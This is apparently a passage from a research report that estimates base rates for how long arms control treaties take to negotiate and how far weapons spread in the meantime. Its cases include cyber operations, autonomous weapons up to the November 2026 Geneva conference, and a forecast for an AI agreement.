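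Verification is even harder. A country can show its missiles to inspectors without making them less useful, but many hacking tools rely on flaws that the software's maker has not discovered. A state that showed inspectors such a tool would risk losing it, because the maker could then fix the flaw. Hacking also has no equivalent of the enrichment plant for inspectors to watch, and a state that promised to destroy its tools could keep copies.

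The victim of an attack also has to show who did it. In February 2018 malicious software disrupted the opening of the Winter Olympics in South Korea. Its makers had planted clues pointing to North Korea, and the United States did not charge Russian officers until October 2020. Investigators have become much better at identifying attackers, but a government that accuses another often has to choose between publishing its evidence and protecting its sources.

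Governments disagree on whether cyber operations need new law. The United States and its allies say that existing law applies and that a treaty no one can verify would constrain only the states that chose to comply. They also fear that a treaty could legitimise censorship. Russia and China say that the existing rules leave gaps. On autonomous weapons, however, Russia argues that existing humanitarian law is enough, which suggests that governments choose legal arguments that suit their interests.

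States have overcome each of these obstacles elsewhere. The two cybercrime treaties handled definitions by listing offences. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors and took only three years to adopt. Its drafters were helped by the fact that Britain and the United States had already given up biological weapons, though the Soviet Union secretly kept its own. Cyber negotiators lack that advantage, because states use hacking every day for spying and sabotage well short of war, and those with the best hackers gain most from the absence of rules. This fits Scharre and Lamberth's conclusion that military value matters most.

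### Autonomous weapons, from 2013 to the autumn of 2026

In April 2013 Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, called on states to suspend the development of lethal autonomous robots until they had agreed on rules. The following month Pakistan became the first state to call for a ban. That November the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons decided to discuss the subject. They held informal meetings from 2014 to 2016 and then set up a Group of Governmental Experts, which first met in November 2017.

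The group agreed on 11 non-binding guiding principles in 2019, but the 2021 review conference could not agree to start negotiations. In November 2023 the parties gave the group a firmer task, which was to formulate by consensus "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (UNODA, 2025). This wording left open whether the instrument would be binding. Like the chemical working group of 1980, the experts could discuss what a treaty might contain but could not negotiate one.

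The group's Dutch chair kept a rolling text of these elements. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a transcript of the chair's report to other delegates (United Nations, 2026). Løvold, who writes for Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty, calls the final report heavily watered down and blames changes by the United States and Russia.

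Treaty supporters now had a text and wanted a mandate to negotiate. In October, Løvold (2026) reported in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had asked for 25 days of negotiation in 2027 and a draft protocol the same year. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee at the November conference, proposed a draft mandate for 15 days of talks in 2027 and another 15 in 2028, with a draft protocol at the end.

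### The Geneva conference of November 2026

The review conference opened in Geneva on Monday 16 November. Russia objected to the agenda on the first day. It also wanted to keep out observers, including the European Union, so delegates had to cancel some formal meetings and continue informally. The United States proposed five more years of talks aimed at optional guidelines, according to Stanciuc. The Pentagon had set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October.

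Schialer's proposal had a clear majority early in the week, Løvold reports, and a dozen states wanted a one-year deadline instead. By Thursday evening delegates had put square brackets around all its operative parts. On Friday afternoon a new draft spoke of a "framework protocol", a term that hardly anyone present could explain. Through the night the draft changed again and again:

- a protocol, which would bind the states that joined it;
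- an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions, on the presumption that it would be a protocol;
- an instrument with binding and non-binding elements, without that presumption;
- at about 2:00, a mandate to "negotiate" an instrument that would include prohibitions and restrictions;
- by 3:30, a mandate to "elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions.

The last version passed at about 4:30 on Saturday morning. Russia's chief delegate had reportedly insisted that Moscow had given no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. Under the decision, the experts will work for two years and report back in 2028. The states party to the convention will then have to decide by consensus whether to make the result a binding protocol, so Russia and the United States can still block it.

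Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules, and France asked for a mixture of binding and non-binding parts. Britain, South Korea and Japan are American allies, and some of them might soften if Washington did. But these countries account for a large part of the world's arms industry.

### Which count of supporters to use

Published figures for the number of states in favour run from 76 to 163, and each of them is correct for a different question.

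On 29 October, 163 states voted in a General Assembly committee for the convention's parties to "advance to negotiations on an instrument" on autonomous weapons. The United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel voted against, and nine states abstained, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026). The resolution did not say that the instrument should be binding, so a state could vote for it and still prefer guidelines.

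According to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), 130 states have expressed general support for a legally binding instrument since the group began keeping track, and 76 are ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text. Seventy of those 76 are parties to the convention, a majority of its 128 members. Around 100 countries backed binding rules at the November conference, according to the Reuters report in Chronicle.lu's *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026).

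The figure of 130 is the best measure of how many states might join a treaty, but the five votes against are a better guide to whether a treaty will limit the technology. Automated Decision Research also looked at the 26 countries that spoke most often in the March 2026 talks, a group that includes most of the states with a serious stake. Thirteen of them, or half, wanted a legal instrument, compared with about two thirds of governments worldwide. Eight did not want one, and five had not declared a position.

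### Progress or failure?

According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that it could look like a glass half full or half empty. The conference president, the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, said states had agreed to launch the "elaboration" of an international instrument. The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) quotes him as saying that the talks should determine which weapons humanitarian law already forbids and which it leaves open to regulation. Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026) reproduces a Swiss foreign ministry release that described a mandate to begin drafting.

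Campaigners saw the result as a defeat. The coalition Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down". The physicist Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, complained that states had agreed only to talk "for the 14th year". A diplomat from a country that wanted new legal rules told Reuters that the result was disappointing but "could have been much worse".

The optimists have some grounds for their view, since the new mandate covers an instrument itself and sets a date, whereas the 2023 mandate covered the elements of one. The experts also met their last deadline. But the UN Secretary-General had asked for a binding treaty by the end of 2026, and the parties will reach 2028 without having settled whether they want one. Russia struck out the words that would have committed states to anything. If the group produces guidelines in 2028, the treaty effort in this forum will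 have failed at the conference.

For a base rate, this case counts as one where formal talks have not started, because no body has yet begun work on the text of a binding rule. More than 13 years have passed since the first proposal. If the experts do draft a protocol, formal talks will count as having started in 2027, when the group starts work under the new mandate.

States that want a treaty could also leave the forum, as they did in the Ottawa and Oslo processes on landmines and cluster munitions. Or they could ask the General Assembly for a mandate, which requires only a majority. Russia did that on cybercrime in 2019 with 79 votes, and the supporters of talks on autonomous weapons have twice as many. Either route could produce a treaty in a few years, but probably without the United States, Russia or Israel, as with the landmine ban.

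### How far cyber forces have spread

Counts of cyber forces are less reliable than counts of bombs because states hide their cyber units and because spying and attacking are hard to tell apart. The same problems make a cyber treaty hard to verify. Three measures of the spread of cyber forces give different dates.

One sign of the spread of cyber operations is the creation of military units. The Pentagon set up a joint unit to defend its networks in 1998 and gave it an attack role about two years later. South Korea opened a cyber command in 2010, the same year U.S. Cyber Command began work. Britain announced in 2013 that it was building an offensive force, and the Netherlands set up its command in 2014.

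Another measure is the date of each state's first disruptive attack. Hackers linked to Russia flooded Estonian websites in 2007 and Georgian ones in 2008. In 2010, researchers discovered Stuxnet, a program that wrecked Iranian centrifuges and that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel. Investigators blamed Iran for wiping some 30,000 computers at the Saudi oil company Aramco in 2012, and North Korea for attacks on South Korean banks and broadcasters in 2013. By this measure, the fifth state gained the capability in about 2013.

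Intelligence agencies give the highest estimates of how many countries are developing cyberattack capabilities. American intelligence chiefs told the Senate in January 2017 that more than 30 were doing so.

Based on all the measures, the second state to have a cyber force probably got it around 2000, the fifth between 2010 and 2013, and the tenth in about 2014. These dates could be off by several years, and they are more likely to be too late than too early, because a state can run a secret unit for a long time before anyone notices. Russia brought the subject to the UN in 1998, when very few states had such a force, but the technology spread to at least 30 countries while the talks went on.

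Individual tools can spread much faster than units. In April 2017 an unknown group published hacking tools stolen from the US National Security Agency. North Korean hackers used one of them in a May attack that hit British hospitals. Russian military intelligence used the same tool against Ukraine in June, and the damage reached companies around the world. The agency had kept the tool to itself for years, but two US rivals had used it within about ten weeks of its publication.

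### Armed drones and weapons that choose targets

The United States fired missiles from a drone in Afghanistan in October 2001. Israel had armed drones by about 2004 and Britain by 2008. China then began to export them, and around 2015 Pakistan, Iraq and Nigeria used armed drones on their own territory. The fifth state acquired armed drones in about 2011 and the tenth in about 2015. Counts made around 2020 ranged from some 20 states to nearly 40, depending on which aircraft the researchers included. The Turkish firm Baykar alone has since signed export deals with more than 30 countries, so the current number of states is probably well above 40. Armed groups have drones too, and the Islamic State was dropping grenades from hobby quadcopters in 2016.

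An armed drone usually has a human operator who chooses what to hit. The number of states with weapons that choose their own targets depends on the definition. In 1980 the American navy installed its first Phalanx gun, which automatically detects and fires at incoming missiles. By the mid-2010s at least 30 countries used automatic defences of this kind. Israel's Harpy, a drone that circles until it detects a radar and then dives into it, has been on the market since the 1990s, and its buyers include China, India, South Korea and Turkey. The fifth country to acquire such a weapon probably did so in the 2000s.

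The Geneva talks mostly concern newer weapons, which use AI to recognise vehicles or people. UN investigators reported in 2021 that a Turkish-made drone in Libya had been programmed in 2020 to attack without a link to its operator, although they could not show that it had killed anyone. According to ABC News, activists say such drones have since struck targets on their own in a few conflicts but are not yet widely used. There is no reliable list of who has these weapons. A state with camera-guided attack drones can add automatic targeting through new software, and outsiders could not see the change. The number of states with armed drones is therefore a rough guide to how many could soon have autonomous ones.

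Under the narrow definition of autonomous weapons, diplomats started discussing them several years before they appeared, as they had with blinding lasers. But no army had built its plans around blinding lasers, while the Pentagon now has a command for autonomous warfare, and Ukraine and Russia both depend on drones.

The table marks the unfinished cases, with durations as of December 2026.

| | Cybercrime (Budapest) | Cybercrime (UN) | State conduct in cyberspace | Autonomous weapons |
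|---|---|---|---|---|
| First proposal | 1997 | 2016 | 1998 | 2013 |
| Formal talks | 1997 | February 2022 (mandate December 2019) | None | None; mandate to "elaborate" an instrument, November 2026 |
| Adoption | 8 November 2001 | 24 December 2024 | Unfinished after 28 years | Unfinished after 13 years; report due in 2028 |
| Entry into force | 1 July 2004 | Unfinished; 3 of 40 ratifications | None | None |
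| Key states | United States joined; Russia and China did not | Russia and China signed; United States did not | No treaty | No treaty |
| Second holder | Not applicable | Not applicable | About 2000 | 1990s for radar-seeking drones; about 2004 for armed drones |
| Fifth holder | Not applicable | Not applicable | 2010 to 2013 | 2000s for radar-seeking drones; about 2011 for armed drones |
| Tenth holder | Not applicable | Not applicable | About 2014 | Unclear for radar-seeking drones; about 2015 for armed drones |

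## Calculating a base rate for negotiating time

Economists and political scientists have measured how long states take to agree on a treaty once they start talking, both for trade deals and for treaties in general. Most of their averages fall between two and four years, but these cover only talks that succeeded. For weapons treaties, including talks that failed or are still going on roughly doubles the typical time.

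### Published studies of negotiating time

Gilligan and Simonelli (2006), in *International Multilateral Agreement Negotiations*, introduced a database of 170 agreements on many subjects, which records how long the talks lasted, who made the first proposal and how many states took part. Simonelli (2011), in *Bargaining over International Multilateral Agreements*, analysed 168 agreements and found that when an intergovernmental organisation made the first proposal, talks took longer on security matters but were shorter on other matters. Security talks may take longer because governments dislike having an outside body set the agenda for their defence.

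Trade talks are the best-studied negotiations because there are so many of them. In *Why Do Trade Negotiations Take So Long?*, Moser and Rose (2012) examined 88 regional trade agreements from 1988 to 2009, which took an average of 28 months from the announcement of talks to the announcement of a deal. They estimate that doubling the number of parties cuts the rate at which unfinished talks reach a deal by about 36%, and that including countries from more than one region halves it. Richer countries and those more open to trade finished sooner.

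The worldwide trade rounds fit this pattern. The first, in 1947, involved 23 countries and took six months. The Uruguay Round, with 123 participants, took 91 months, and the Doha Round, with 153, was still unfinished after more than ten years. The later rounds also covered far more subjects, so the number of countries is only part of the reason they took longer.

New commitments also take time. *Seal the Deal?* (Lechner and Wüthrich, 2016) studied 198 trade negotiations and found that democracies usually conclude them faster than autocracies. They lose that advantage when about a fifth or more of a deal's provisions go beyond their earlier agreements.

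Bearce, Eldredge and Jolliff (2015), in *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?*, found that in a random sample of agreements on different subjects, those with no end date took twice as long to negotiate as those that had one or were otherwise short-term. Negotiators bargain harder over terms they expect to last for decades. States may also put end dates mainly on the easier agreements, which would produce the same result.

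A study of signed agreements cannot show how often talks fail. *Choosing not to conclude* (Konken 2021) traced every attempt by the United States or Canada to negotiate a preferential trade agreement between 1980 and 2020. An attempt counted as failed if the parties had not met for 18 months and had no plans to meet in the next 12. About 46% failed, after at least 161 years of talks in total. The failure rate for investment treaties was lower, at 33%, in an earlier dataset from *What Can We Learn from Failed Economic Negotiations?* (Konken and Lee 2020).

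Andersson Sundén and colleagues used the Uppsala database of 128 arms control agreements to study ratification rather than negotiating times. They found no significant link between a treaty's design and its ratification gap, though treaties with more verification mechanisms had, if anything, a slightly smaller gap. So a demanding treaty may be slower to write, but there is no sign that states are then less willing to ratify it. According to the Alva Myrdal Centre's *AMC Data*, the project also covers negotiations, so researchers may eventually be able to use it to measure how long negotiations take.

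### Guest's estimate for an AI agreement

In 2023 Oliver Guest, a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, used this kind of evidence to estimate how long the United States and China would need to agree on rules for training powerful AI models. Guest chose five reference classes, found the average negotiating time for each and gave each a weight.

| Reference class | Weight | Mean years | What the years cover |
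|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic arms treaties between Washington and Moscow | 10% | 3.4 | Start of formal talks to signature |
| First agreements on each main category of nuclear weapons | 20% | 3.9 | Start of formal talks to signature |
| Inspection agreements between richer states and the IAEA | 20% | 9.4 | Joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty to entry into force |
| Multilateral agreements since 1945 | 20% | 2.9 | First written proposal to signature |
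| Multilateral security agreements since 1945 that a great power proposed | 30% | 3.2 | First written proposal to signature |

The weighted average is 0.1 × 3.4 + 0.2 × 3.9 + 0.2 × 9.4 + 0.2 × 2.9 + 0.3 × 3.2, or about 4.5 years. The last two classes use Simonelli's data.

The inspection agreements contribute 1.9 of those 4.5 years, although they are the least similar to a new treaty. Each one applied a treaty that a state had already joined, and many governments did not hurry. Without that class, the average falls to 3.3 years.

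Guest lowered the estimate to four years, with a 90% range of two to eight, mainly because leaders who feared a catastrophe would negotiate faster than usual. The four years start once officials and the public are worried enough about extreme risks from AI to make drastic measures possible. Guest put the chance of serious talks after that point at about 40% if advocates pushed hard for an agreement. This figure combines a 60% chance that the United States and its allies would agree on what to propose with a 70% chance that serious talks with China would follow. Guest also thought it 70% likely that states would be following a signed agreement, formally or informally, within six months.

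Guest acknowledges several weaknesses. Some agreements appear in more than one class, so the data look less spread out than they are. The averages leave out progress that states made before formal talks began. Guest found no data on how often proposed agreements come about, so the 40% is based on judgement. Guest also did not check how long verification systems usually take to set up.

A bigger problem is that all five classes contain only completed agreements. The four-year figure is therefore an estimate of how long talks would take if they succeeded, not of when an agreement becomes likely. The 40% does not account for talks that fail, because it is only the chance that serious talks would start.

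### Fifteen attempts since 1945

For weapons treaties, the base rate can include failed attempts. The list below covers attempts involving at least three states since 1945 to limit a weapon or a military activity. It leaves out New START and the American-Soviet chemical talks of 1976 to 1980, which had only two parties, and the cybercrime treaties, which cover criminal rather than military activity.

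For most cases, the count runs from the start of formal talks to adoption. For state hacking and autonomous weapons, it starts at the first meeting of a UN expert group on the subject, because no body has yet had a mandate to negotiate a treaty on either. This is looser than the rule for chemical weapons, which excludes the years before the drafting mandate. But leaving out these two cases would remove the subjects that states have been least willing to negotiate on, which are also the closest to AI.

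Nine of the 15 attempts ended in a treaty. Those nine took a median of 2.4 years and an average of 2.7, which is close to the averages in the published studies. The other six either stopped without a treaty or are still going on, so they have no finishing time.

### The Kaplan-Meier method

In 1958 the statisticians Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published a way to estimate how long something lasts from both finished and unfinished cases. Doctors use it to estimate how long patients survive when some are still alive at the end of a study. For treaties, "survival" means the talks have not yet produced a text.

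The forecaster first orders the attempts from shortest to longest. For each attempt that produced a treaty, the forecaster multiplies the share of attempts still without one by (n − 1)/n, where n is the number of attempts that lasted at least that long. An attempt that ended without a treaty, or is still going on today, lowers n by one but leaves the share unchanged, so it counts only for as long as it was observed.

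The share starts at 100%. The 2017 nuclear prohibition treaty took 0.3 years, so the share falls to 14/15, or 93%. The Baruch Plan failed after about 0.7 years, which leaves 13 attempts. The landmine ban took 0.9 years, so the share falls to 12/13 of 93%, or 86%.

| Years | Attempt | Result | Attempts that lasted this long | Share still without a treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Nuclear prohibition | Treaty | 15 | 93% |
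| 0.7 | Baruch Plan | Abandoned | 14 | 93% |
| 0.9 | Landmines | Treaty | 13 | 86% |
| 1.0 | Blinding lasers | Treaty | 12 | 79% |
| 1.3 | Cluster munitions | Treaty | 11 | 72% |
| 2.4 | Biological weapons | Treaty | 10 | 65% |
| 2.6 | Complete test ban, 1994 | Treaty | 9 | 57% |
| 2.8 | Non-proliferation | Treaty | 8 | 50.3% |
| 3.0 | Complete test ban, 1977 | Abandoned | 7 | 50.3% |
| 4.8 | Partial test ban | Treaty | 6 | 42% |
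| 6.5 | Biological inspections | Abandoned | 5 | 42% |
| 8 | Chemical weapons | Treaty | 4 | 31% |
| 9 so far | Autonomous weapons | No treaty | 3 | 31% |
| Over 20 so far | State hacking | No treaty | 2 | 31% |
| 31 so far | Fissile material | No treaty | 1 | 31% |

The median is the time at which the share falls below half. Here it is 4.8 years, twice the median of 2.4 years for finished treaties alone. The exact lengths of the last three cases don't affect this result, because all three have already lasted longer than the slowest successful negotiation.

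The 4.8-year median is fragile. After 2.8 years the share was already 50.3%, so a tiny change in the list could lower the median to about three years. The partial test ban grew out of talks on a complete ban, and recording those talks as a failure raises the median to eight years.

With only 15 cases, chance also has a large effect on the estimates. The best estimate is that half of all attempts produce a treaty within three years, with a 95% confidence interval from about a quarter to three quarters. The interval for the median time to a treaty starts at a little over a year and has no upper bound.

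The method also assumes that talks drop out of the count for reasons unrelated to how long they would have taken. The Baruch Plan does not fit that assumption, since the parties gave it up because they could not agree. If we instead suppose that abandoned talks would never have succeeded and keep them in the count permanently, the median stays at 4.8 years, but the share of talks that never produces a treaty rises from 31% to 40%.

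### Which attempts should count?

The table shows how the result changes with the list.

| Attempts included | Median in years | Treaty within three years | Treaty within five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nine that produced a treaty | 2.4 | 78% | 89% |
| The 13 with formal talks | 2.8 | 58% | 69% |
| All 15 | 4.8 | 50% | 58% |
| 12, without the bans on landmines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons | 8 | 36% | 47% |
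| All 15, with those three bans as unfinished | Not reached | 29% | 37% |

The last two rows show two ways of handling the three treaties that the United States, Russia and China have not joined. One row drops them, which removes the easiest successes. The other counts them as unfinished, so it measures how long it takes to get a treaty that includes at least the United States and Russia. Fewer than half of the attempts have produced one.

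The right row depends on the forecast. All 15 attempts are a fair guide to how soon some group of willing states could write an AI treaty, though they may overestimate the time needed. If the treaty has to bind the states that build the technology, the last two rows are better. Leaving out both the three bans and the two subjects without formal talks gives 4.8 years again, so about five years is a reasonable central figure, with three and eight as plausible alternatives.

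All these figures combine treaties from different periods. The six treaties that both the United States and Russia have at least signed date from 1963 to 1996. The three adopted since then are bans that the United States, Russia and China have not joined. A forecaster who thinks the last 30 years are a better guide than the Cold War and its immediate aftermath should expect talks to take longer than the table suggests.

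The 15 attempts are not independent, so the effective sample is smaller than 15. Seven concern nuclear weapons, including three on nuclear tests. Many of the 15 took place in the same Geneva forum, with the same governments and sometimes the same diplomats. The list also omits some attempts, such as the failed 2011 protocol on cluster munitions, which overlaps with the cluster munitions ban.

### From first proposal to entry into force

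Counting only the talks leaves out the wait before them and the ratifications afterwards. The next table splits the total time for the nine treaties into those three parts. The figures are rounded, so the parts do not always add up exactly to the total.

| Treaty | Years from proposal to talks | Years of talks | Years from adoption to entry into force | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmines | 2 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 5 |
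| Biological weapons | 1 | 2.4 | 3.3 | 7 |
| Partial test ban | 4 | 4.8 | 0.2 | 9 |
| Non-proliferation | 7 | 2.8 | 1.7 | 12 |
| Blinding lasers | 8 | 1.0 | 2.8 | 12 |
| Chemical weapons | 16 | 8 | 4.7 | 29 |
| Cluster munitions | 33 | 1.3 | 2.2 | 36 |
| Complete test ban | 40 | 2.6 | 30 so far | 72 so far |
| Nuclear prohibition | 71 | 0.3 | 3.5 | 75 |

The median wait before talks began was eight years, longer than the median times for the talks (2.4 years) and entry into force (2.8 years) combined. The wait also varied far more than the other two stages, from one year to 71.

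The median total for these nine treaties is 12 years. The calculation should also include five cases that have not produced an agreement. The Baruch Plan lasted about a year, and the effort to add inspections to the biological convention lasted ten, from 1991 to 2001. Talks on autonomous weapons, state hacking and fissile material have been open for 13, 28 and 33 years. The failed test-ban talks of 1977 are not a separate case because they belong to the same proposal as the 1996 treaty. With all 14 cases, the Kaplan-Meier median rises to 29 years.

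That number depends heavily on the Chemical Weapons Convention, the only case that took between 12 and 36 years. A safer summary is that 40% of proposals became law within 12 years and most of the others took at least a generation, if they succeeded at all. If the three bans without the great powers count as unfinished, the share in force never reaches half.

Even 29 years is probably too short, because proposals that never led to talks are missing from the list. Bennett planned a separate section on arms control initiatives that failed completely. The interviewees agreed that there must have been plenty but could not identify them precisely enough to study. Konken calls the full set of proposed trade agreements "unknowable", since many are never more than a conversation between officials. For arms control, the best starting point may be Kreps's dataset in *The Institutional Design of Arms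 Control Agreements*, which lists agreements proposed since 1945 and the dates of those that were signed. It could give a better estimate of the wait, but even a thorough list will favour proposals that somebody took seriously.

### What makes talks longer or shorter

A forecaster can adjust the base rate for the features of a particular case. Bennett's interviews with negotiators suggest several adjustments, and the 15 attempts provide a rough check on each.

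The trade studies found that talks with more parties take longer. Negotiators also told Bennett that talks move at the pace of the slowest state, and that many treaties began in a small group before opening to others. Weapons treaties don't follow this pattern. Three governments needed almost five years to agree on the partial test ban, while around a hundred finished the landmine ban in 11 months. Everyone in the landmine talks had already accepted a total ban, but the three nuclear powers disagreed about inspections, the main issue in their talks. Agreement on the goal seems to matter more than the number of states.

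**The consensus rule.** In the talks on landmines, cluster munitions and the nuclear prohibition, a majority could adopt the text. All three finished within 16 months, though the main producers stayed away. In the other 12 attempts, one important government could block the result. Six of these produced a treaty, including the complete test ban, which needed a vote in the General Assembly to get past India's objection. Bennett's interviewees said that governments were reluctant to block a decision alone until the 1990s but now do so routinely, sometimes to win a concession on an unrelated matter. If they are right, the consensus talks that succeeded during the Cold War make the rule seem less of an obstacle than it is today.

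Bennett concluded that a treaty with verification is less likely to be finished, but more likely to work in the long run if it is finished. Seven of the 15 attempts sought inspections to the end, and only three of them succeeded: the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the complete test ban and the Chemical Weapons Convention. Six of the other eight produced a treaty, including the partial test ban, which the parties dropped inspections to finish. This is the clearest difference in the record, but it rests on very few cases, and governments tend to ask for inspections on the weapons they care about most.

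**Years of preparation.** Bennett's point that technical work often starts decades before the talks applies above all to verification in the test ban and the chemical convention, where the technical answers were ready when the politics changed. The durations do not show that preparation shortens talks, though it plausibly does. All three treaties that waited more than 30 years for talks then took less than three years to negotiate, but so did four of the six that waited less. Preparation probably matters more for whether negotiators can use a political opening when it comes. The durations cannot show this effect, because an opening that nobody was ready for produces no treaty to measure.

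The protocol on blinding lasers is the only arms control treaty Bennett found that was not a response to a shock, meaning a disaster or an urgent threat. But Bennett studied mostly successful treaties, so the study can't show how often a shock leads to nothing. The 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid did not lead to talks on a cyber treaty, and Iraq used gas for years in the 1980s before the talks on chemical weapons made real progress. Shocks can also end talks. According to Bennett's interviewees, the United States and the Soviet Union dropped a planned ban on anti-satellite weapons after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. A shock is therefore better evidence that talks will start than that they will finish quickly.

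Bennett cites research showing that states rarely agree to limit a weapon when the technology is widespread and its military and civilian uses are hard to separate. Inspectors would have to look at so much that they would also see things governments want to keep secret. The Biological Weapons Convention is the exception, and it has no inspectors. Bennett says agreements on artificial intelligence may run into the same problem.

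Bennett also found that shorter talks are more likely to succeed, because less can go wrong. During long talks, governments fall, security conditions change and diplomats move on. Some interviewees described new delegates who didn't know that their country had objected to a clause only to gain something elsewhere. The link between length and success may also be partly due to subject matter, since talks on easy subjects tend to be short and to succeed.

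Seven of the 15 attempts produced a treaty in their first three years. Of the six that lasted longer, only two have done so. Based on the Kaplan-Meier shares, a negotiation that passes three years without a treaty has about a 37% chance of producing one by its eighth year. Whatever the cause of this pattern, a forecaster who gave a new negotiation a 50% chance of success within three years should lower the odds if the third anniversary passes without a text, and should not assume that a long negotiation must be close to its end.

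## How fast the weapons spread compared with their treaties

The table below shows how many states held each weapon at four points: when a government or official body first proposed the rule, when states adopted a treaty, when the treaty entered into force, and at the latest count. There is no reliable count of states with autonomous weapons, so that row uses armed drones.

| Weapon and rule | First proposal | Adoption | Entry into force | Latest count |
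|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blinding lasers | 0 (1986) | 0, with at least 2 testing or selling prototypes (1995) | 0 (1998) | None known |
| Biological weapons | About 5 programmes (1968) | About 4 (1971) | About 4 (1975) | 6 or 7 suspected (2006 to 2012) |
| Nuclear weapons: non-proliferation | 3 (1958) | 6 (1968) | 6 (1970) | 9 |
| Nuclear weapons: complete test ban | 3 (1954) | 8 (1996) | Not in force | 9 |
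| Nuclear weapons: prohibition | 1 (1946) | 9 (2017) | 9 (2021) | 9 |
| Chemical weapons | Perhaps 10 (1968) | Up to 20 (1992) | Up to 20 (1997) | About 6 (2010) |
| Cluster munitions | Unknown (1974) | Close to 90 (2008) | Close to 90 (2010) | At least 47 (2022) |
| Landmines | Over 100 (1994) | Over 100 (1997) | At least 108 (1999) | Up to 30 outside the treaty (2019) |
| State hacking | Perhaps 1 (1998) | No treaty | No treaty | More than 30 (2017) |
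| Autonomous weapons, counted as armed drones | 5 to 10 (2013) | No treaty | No treaty | More than 40 |

The nuclear figures are probably right to within one state, but the chemical and biological ones are much less certain. Tucker's *The Future of Chemical Weapons* (2010) puts the number of states with chemical weapons at nearly twenty in the 1980s and half a dozen in 2010, but the 1968 figure is a guess. Leitenberg's *Biological Weapons* reports that, from 1988 onwards, American officials told Congress that four states had offensive biological programmes in 1972. The 1968 biological figure adds the United States, which had not yet given up its own programme.

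Since 1945, every treaty on a weapon that armies already had in service came after at least four states had acquired it. Early proposals did not help much. Two were made when at most one state had the weapon. The 1946 proposal on the atomic bomb led to a treaty 71 years later, and no nuclear-armed state has joined it. The 1998 proposal on hacking has not led to a treaty.

Weapons also kept spreading before and during negotiations. The number of nuclear-armed states doubled between the first proposal of a non-proliferation treaty and its adoption. *Chemical Weapons in the Middle East* (Carus 1988) counted six countries in the region that could wage chemical warfare. A decade earlier, only two had more than limited capabilities. Talks in Geneva on a chemical weapons ban were under way for most of that decade. In a mid-1980s estimate, the CIA warned that the spread was endangering the ban because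 the new holders might refuse to join.

Blinding lasers are the exception, since states banned them before any army had adopted them. The Hague declaration of 1899 also came before the weapon it covered, but it collapsed in the first war that tested it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is a different kind of exception, because its negotiators accepted that five states had nuclear weapons (Israel was probably a sixth) and tried to prevent others from getting them.

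### Why some weapons spread faster than others

In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz argued that how fast a new way of fighting spreads depends on its cost and on how much an armed force must change to use it. The cost depends on the price of each unit and on whether the technology has civilian buyers. The organisational change is large when the new method threatens a service's main task or the status of the service's leaders.

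Aircraft carriers are expensive and hard for an organisation to adopt. The Soviet Union tried and failed for decades to master carrier warfare, and most other navies bought submarines and anti-ship missiles to counter carriers instead. Britain invented the carrier, but its admirals were committed to battleships and at first used the planes mainly to spot for the guns. Suicide bombing is cheap but also hard for an organisation to adopt. According to a review of Horowitz's book in Strategic Studies Quarterly, he uses this difficulty to explain why al-Qaeda took up suicide bombing and older groups such as the Provisional IRA did not.

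Critics writing for H-Diplo/ISSF, a forum for reviews in international security, object that Horowitz measures a terrorist group's flexibility by its age, and argue that its size would be a better guide. That objection concerns only one of the cases. A more general limit is that the theory mainly explains which states could adopt a weapon, and not why some of them chose not to. Horowitz accepts this for nuclear weapons and points to American alliances as an explanation.

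Economists have measured the spread of civilian technology far more precisely. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2008) estimated when 15 technologies reached each of 166 countries by looking at how their use grew. Use rises steeply after a technology arrives and then levels off, so a country where growth is still slowing sharply must have started recently. They estimate that steam and motor ships, which date from 1788, reached the United States in 1813, Argentina in 1868, Japan in 1901 and Nigeria in 1959.

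The average lag between invention and adoption was 47 years, and the median was 35. The version published in 2010 put the average at 45 years. Differences between technologies explained 54% of the variation in lags and differences between countries explained 18%, which is a good reason to choose a reference class by type of technology. The lag was about 4.3 years shorter for each decade later that a technology was invented.

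Later studies have largely confirmed the trend. In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (2018), Comin and Mestieri found that poor countries now get new technologies almost as soon as rich ones, but that the gap in how intensively they use them has widened. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo extended the data to 31 technologies in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (2026), a working paper for the World Intellectual Property Organization, and found an average lag of 41 years. The lag was 117 years for mechanical spindles, 39 for cars, six for the internet and two for 4G mobile networks. But some new technologies still spread slowly, with lags of 56 years for solar power and 37 for electric cars.

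Part of the acceleration comes from how the lags are measured. The data on 4G end in 2023, 14 years after the first network opened, so no country in the sample can show a lag longer than 14 years. The data also omit countries that have not yet adopted a technology, much as a list of treaties omits unfinished negotiations. But measurement probably doesn't explain the whole trend, because Comin and Hobijn found almost the same slope before and after 1950.

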